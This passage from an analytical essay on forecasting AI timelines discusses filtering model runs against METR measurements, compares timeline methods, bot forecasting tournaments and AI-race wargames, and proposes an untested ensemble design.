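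Together, these two effects would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, well below METR's central estimate of about two. Either AI helps more than the OpenAI survey implies, as Tadepalli expects, or the acceleration is smaller than METR estimates, or something else contributed. The evidence suggests a real forecasting error, but it is too weak to show how large the error was.

### Why filtering cannot repair a model

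Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the runs in which AI's speed-up matched 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. They then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because in runs that reach 1.7 in November, the speed-up has typically been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Their simpler models gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

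Filtering is a crude version of what weather forecasters do when they give more weight to ensemble members that match a new measurement. It leaves few runs. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, 400 remain, and a second condition removes more. In the remaining runs, some parameters also took values that the modelers had considered unlikely.

Filtering on a single value also ignores measurement error. The table compares strict filtering with the weights a weather forecaster might use, for an invented ensemble and a measured speed-up of 1.7 with a typical error of 0.3.

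| Speed-up in the run | Share of runs before | Share after strict filtering | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| 1.3 | 40% | 0% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0% | 33% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 10% |

After weighting, most of the probability is still on runs below 1.7, because the model assigned them much more probability before weighting and the measurement is too imprecise to rule them out. If the AI Futures Model is reliable, the date will therefore probably be later than February 2027.

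Filtering and weighting runs cannot add a cause that the model leaves out. In the runs that match METR's figure, progress is typically fast because AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a higher level than the authors' simple extrapolation uses. But Halstead noted in August that the authors had not updated some of the model's input data since December, and expected more investment in AI than those data implied. If every run has too little computing power, filtering will select the runs that make up the difference with better AI researchers. Those runs will match the speed-up for the wrong reason and will forecast progress that is too fast in 2027.

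Two measurements can also fit very different patterns of growth. Take the speed-ups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November.

- If the amount above 1 keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, the speed-up will be 9.6 in November 2027.
- If it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, the speed-up will be 2.7.
- If a one-off change caused the rise, the speed-up will stay at 1.7.

All three patterns match both measurements exactly. An ensemble with only one of them will have a narrow range after filtering, but only because the modellers left out the other two. Lifland and colleagues looked for changes to the parameters and the model itself that would explain the miss, but reached no firm conclusion.

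Tadepalli identifies another assumption that METR's evidence can't test. The AI Futures Model assumes that more AI research is enough to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. People who expect a longer wait often think that this step also needs data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR studied only progress towards automating AI research, but filtering on its results also moves the forecast date of the later step.

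### Comparing different timeline models

A set of models with different structures could reveal some of these errors. Sarma and colleagues compare several ways of forecasting when AI will match or surpass people. One is Biological Anchors, a model Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need.

| Method | What it forecasts | Earlier median | Later median |
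|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus community | Artificial general intelligence, by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Biological Anchors | AI at about human level | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer data) |

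Sarma and colleagues treat the general movement towards earlier dates as a real signal that is more reliable than any one date. That seems right, but the rows do not form an ensemble, because the methods forecast different events, whereas the members of a weather ensemble all forecast the same temperature. The same survey gave medians 69 years apart for two descriptions of very advanced AI. Averaging the rows would mix disagreement about the future with disagreement about definitions.

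The methods are also less independent than their variety suggests. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers have all watched the same recent progress, so their shift towards earlier dates may reflect one piece of evidence counted several times. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so can make the same errors. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce Biological Anchors or Tom Davidson's model, which adds feedback from AI research, so mistakes in either could have gone unnoticed.

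### Pooling people and bots

Pooling human forecasts combines many ways of thinking about a question, but some work much better than others. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. So a good record of forecasting elections may be a poor reason to give someone's AI forecasts extra weight.

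Bot tournaments provide better evidence about how large a pool should be, because they score many forecasts within months. In Metaculus's FutureEval series, AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organisers hide the professionals' answers from the bots. To get a team's forecast, Metaculus takes the median of its members' probabilities for a yes-or-no question and the average of their distributions for a numerical one. It chooses the bot team by results on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't earn a place through luck on the questions the professionals also answer.

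In summer 2026, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) notes that a gap this small could easily be due to chance. All 274 bots together scored −12.08. The team of leading bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so adding the other 264 bots erased more than half of the leading bots' improvement since then.

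The spring tournament had a similar pattern. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse, and scores levelled off at about 50 members. The differences among small teams were too noisy to tell which size was best.

Adding bots to an ensemble helps only if their errors differ and are not too large. Suppose ten bots have independent errors of about 10 percentage points each. Their average will typically be off by about 3 points. If 90 more bots join and each forecasts 15 points too high, the group's average will be about 13.5 points too high. Taking the median limits the damage from a few wild forecasts, but not from a majority that is wrong in the same direction.

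Good bots can still make nearly identical forecasts. Some questions on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, come with a current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. If two bots each follow the price that closely, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.976, so the second adds almost nothing. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so stands to benefit from this criticism, but *The Copier Line* also finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the test scored worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it.

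Access to different information may improve an ensemble more than extra members would. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Most winners also pooled several forecasts of their own. These are correlations, so the people who built the winning bots may simply have been more skilled.

One bad input can undo the benefit of variety. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a small experiment comparing five AI agents that had different roles and information with five identical ones. The varied team won on 9 of 14 nights and had the better overall score. But Jozefiak then found that he had got a base rate wrong by a factor of 15, and that a constant forecast would have done as well as either team.

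### Repeating a strategy game

Simulations of AI progress usually leave out how governments and companies respond to one another. In strategy games such as Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies that compete, negotiate and develop new technology. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races between players tended to be destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile, and cyberattacks or unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

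The 43 games are samples of how people play one game, not independent samples of how real governments behave. The game's designers decide which technologies are possible and what players can do, and its organizers judge the results of unexpected moves. Players risk nothing real, and people who sign up for a game about an AI race may expect a race. Even if the games were independent samples of government behavior, the frequency of an outcome that occurred in half of them would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

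Changing the set-up can change what players do. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. A recurring outcome is therefore weak evidence about the world unless it also recurs when the rules change.

Organisers could test this by randomly assigning groups to two versions of a game, one in which players can verify that others are keeping an agreement and one in which they can't. The difference in how often agreements collapse would support a prediction of the second kind, at least about people playing that game. It would be weaker evidence of how often agreements will collapse in reality.

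Games can also influence other forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues list wargames among the sources for *AI 2027*, so a game that ends like the scenario is not entirely independent support for it.

### A design for an AI forecasting ensemble

The following design is an original proposal that combines parts of these methods. Nobody has tested it.

1. Separate teams build models with different structures. One model could centre on feedback from AI research, another on the computing power available for experiments, and a third on data from outside AI research. A fourth could extend past trends and allow for sudden changes of pace. Near copies of a model share one model's weight.

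2. All teams run their models on the same inputs and forecast the same precisely defined quantities. Differences between the results must then come from the models. Each team also runs its model on its own preferred inputs, so that a mistake in the common data does not affect every forecast.

3. Teams publish whole trajectories as well as final dates. For every run, they record quarterly values for computing power, test scores, revenue and AI's effect on the pace of research, and they can't change these afterwards. The AI Futures Project could discover its miss only because its model had produced a figure for November 2026.

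4. Teams run separate branches for different policies, such as no deliberate slowdown, a one-year pause in large training runs, or tighter limits on chip exports. They report each branch separately and do not blend them into one date. A separate group estimates how likely each policy is.

5. An independent group scores the short-range forecasts every quarter, using the same checks as weather centres. It publishes the scores of every model, including those that did badly, and uses them to adjust the weights gradually. One miss should not eliminate a model.

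AI Futures Project has already graded its own numerical predictions, and it updates its forecasts several times a year. The main things still missing are independent checks and a variety of models. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, called for influential AI forecasting models to face scrutiny comparable to that of climate models. They want outside researchers to reproduce the models, test how much each assumption matters, and build competing models with different structures. Red teams would look for circumstances in which the forecasts fail. Sarma and colleagues also propose tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, to show which forecasters deserve more weight.

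Quarterly scoring would need more than a year to show whether an ensemble is reliable. Suppose the group scores ten quantities each quarter, and the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all depend on the same progress in AI. The ten forecasts then provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, or about 22 over three years. Of those 22, about four outcomes should fall outside the range of the ensemble's ten members if it is reliable, and about ten if it has half the proper spread. After one year, the expected counts are about one and three, which are too close to settle much.

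That delay is a serious weakness if a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines most of the infrastructure they recommend would come too late. Teams could start with hindcasts from the data available in 2022 or 2024, though these would be easier to pass than real forecasts because the modellers already know what happened.

The design would have been useful in November even without a long record. In August, forecasters could have published two sets of forecasts of Anthropic's experimental compute and pace of progress, one from the AI Futures Model and one from a model centred on experimental compute. If Anthropic then released figures for both, forecasters could see which explanation fitted better. Without those figures, the two models might match the overall acceleration equally well and still give different forecasts for 2027.

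### What the design could not provide

The share of runs that end in an AI takeover would depend on which models people chose to build, and since there is only one future, it would not be a frequency of actual takeovers. Suppose three models produce a takeover in 60%, 20% and 10% of their runs, for an average of 30%. If another team submits a near copy of the first model and nobody adjusts the weights, the average rises to 37.5%, though nothing about the world has changed. Scoring the models' forecasts of test results and chip supply would reveal little about which of the three figures was closest, since a model can forecast both well and still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

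Using models with different structures also wouldn't protect forecasters from assumptions that every team shares. All the teams would draw on the same short history of AI, and much of their evidence about automated research would come from a few companies that publish only part of what they know. If those companies' measurements overstated AI's contribution, every model fitted to them would too, and forecasters might mistake the models' agreement for confirmation. Red teams might find some of these shared assumptions, but they would miss any that nobody thought to question.

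The ensemble also could not forecast a decision that no model contains. Nobody could have derived the US government's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 from the trends in computing power in the 2021 or 2025 scenarios. A team could add a branch in which the government restricts a leading model, and estimate how much a restriction of three weeks or three years would slow progress, but the modellers would still have to assume the date on which an official signs the order.
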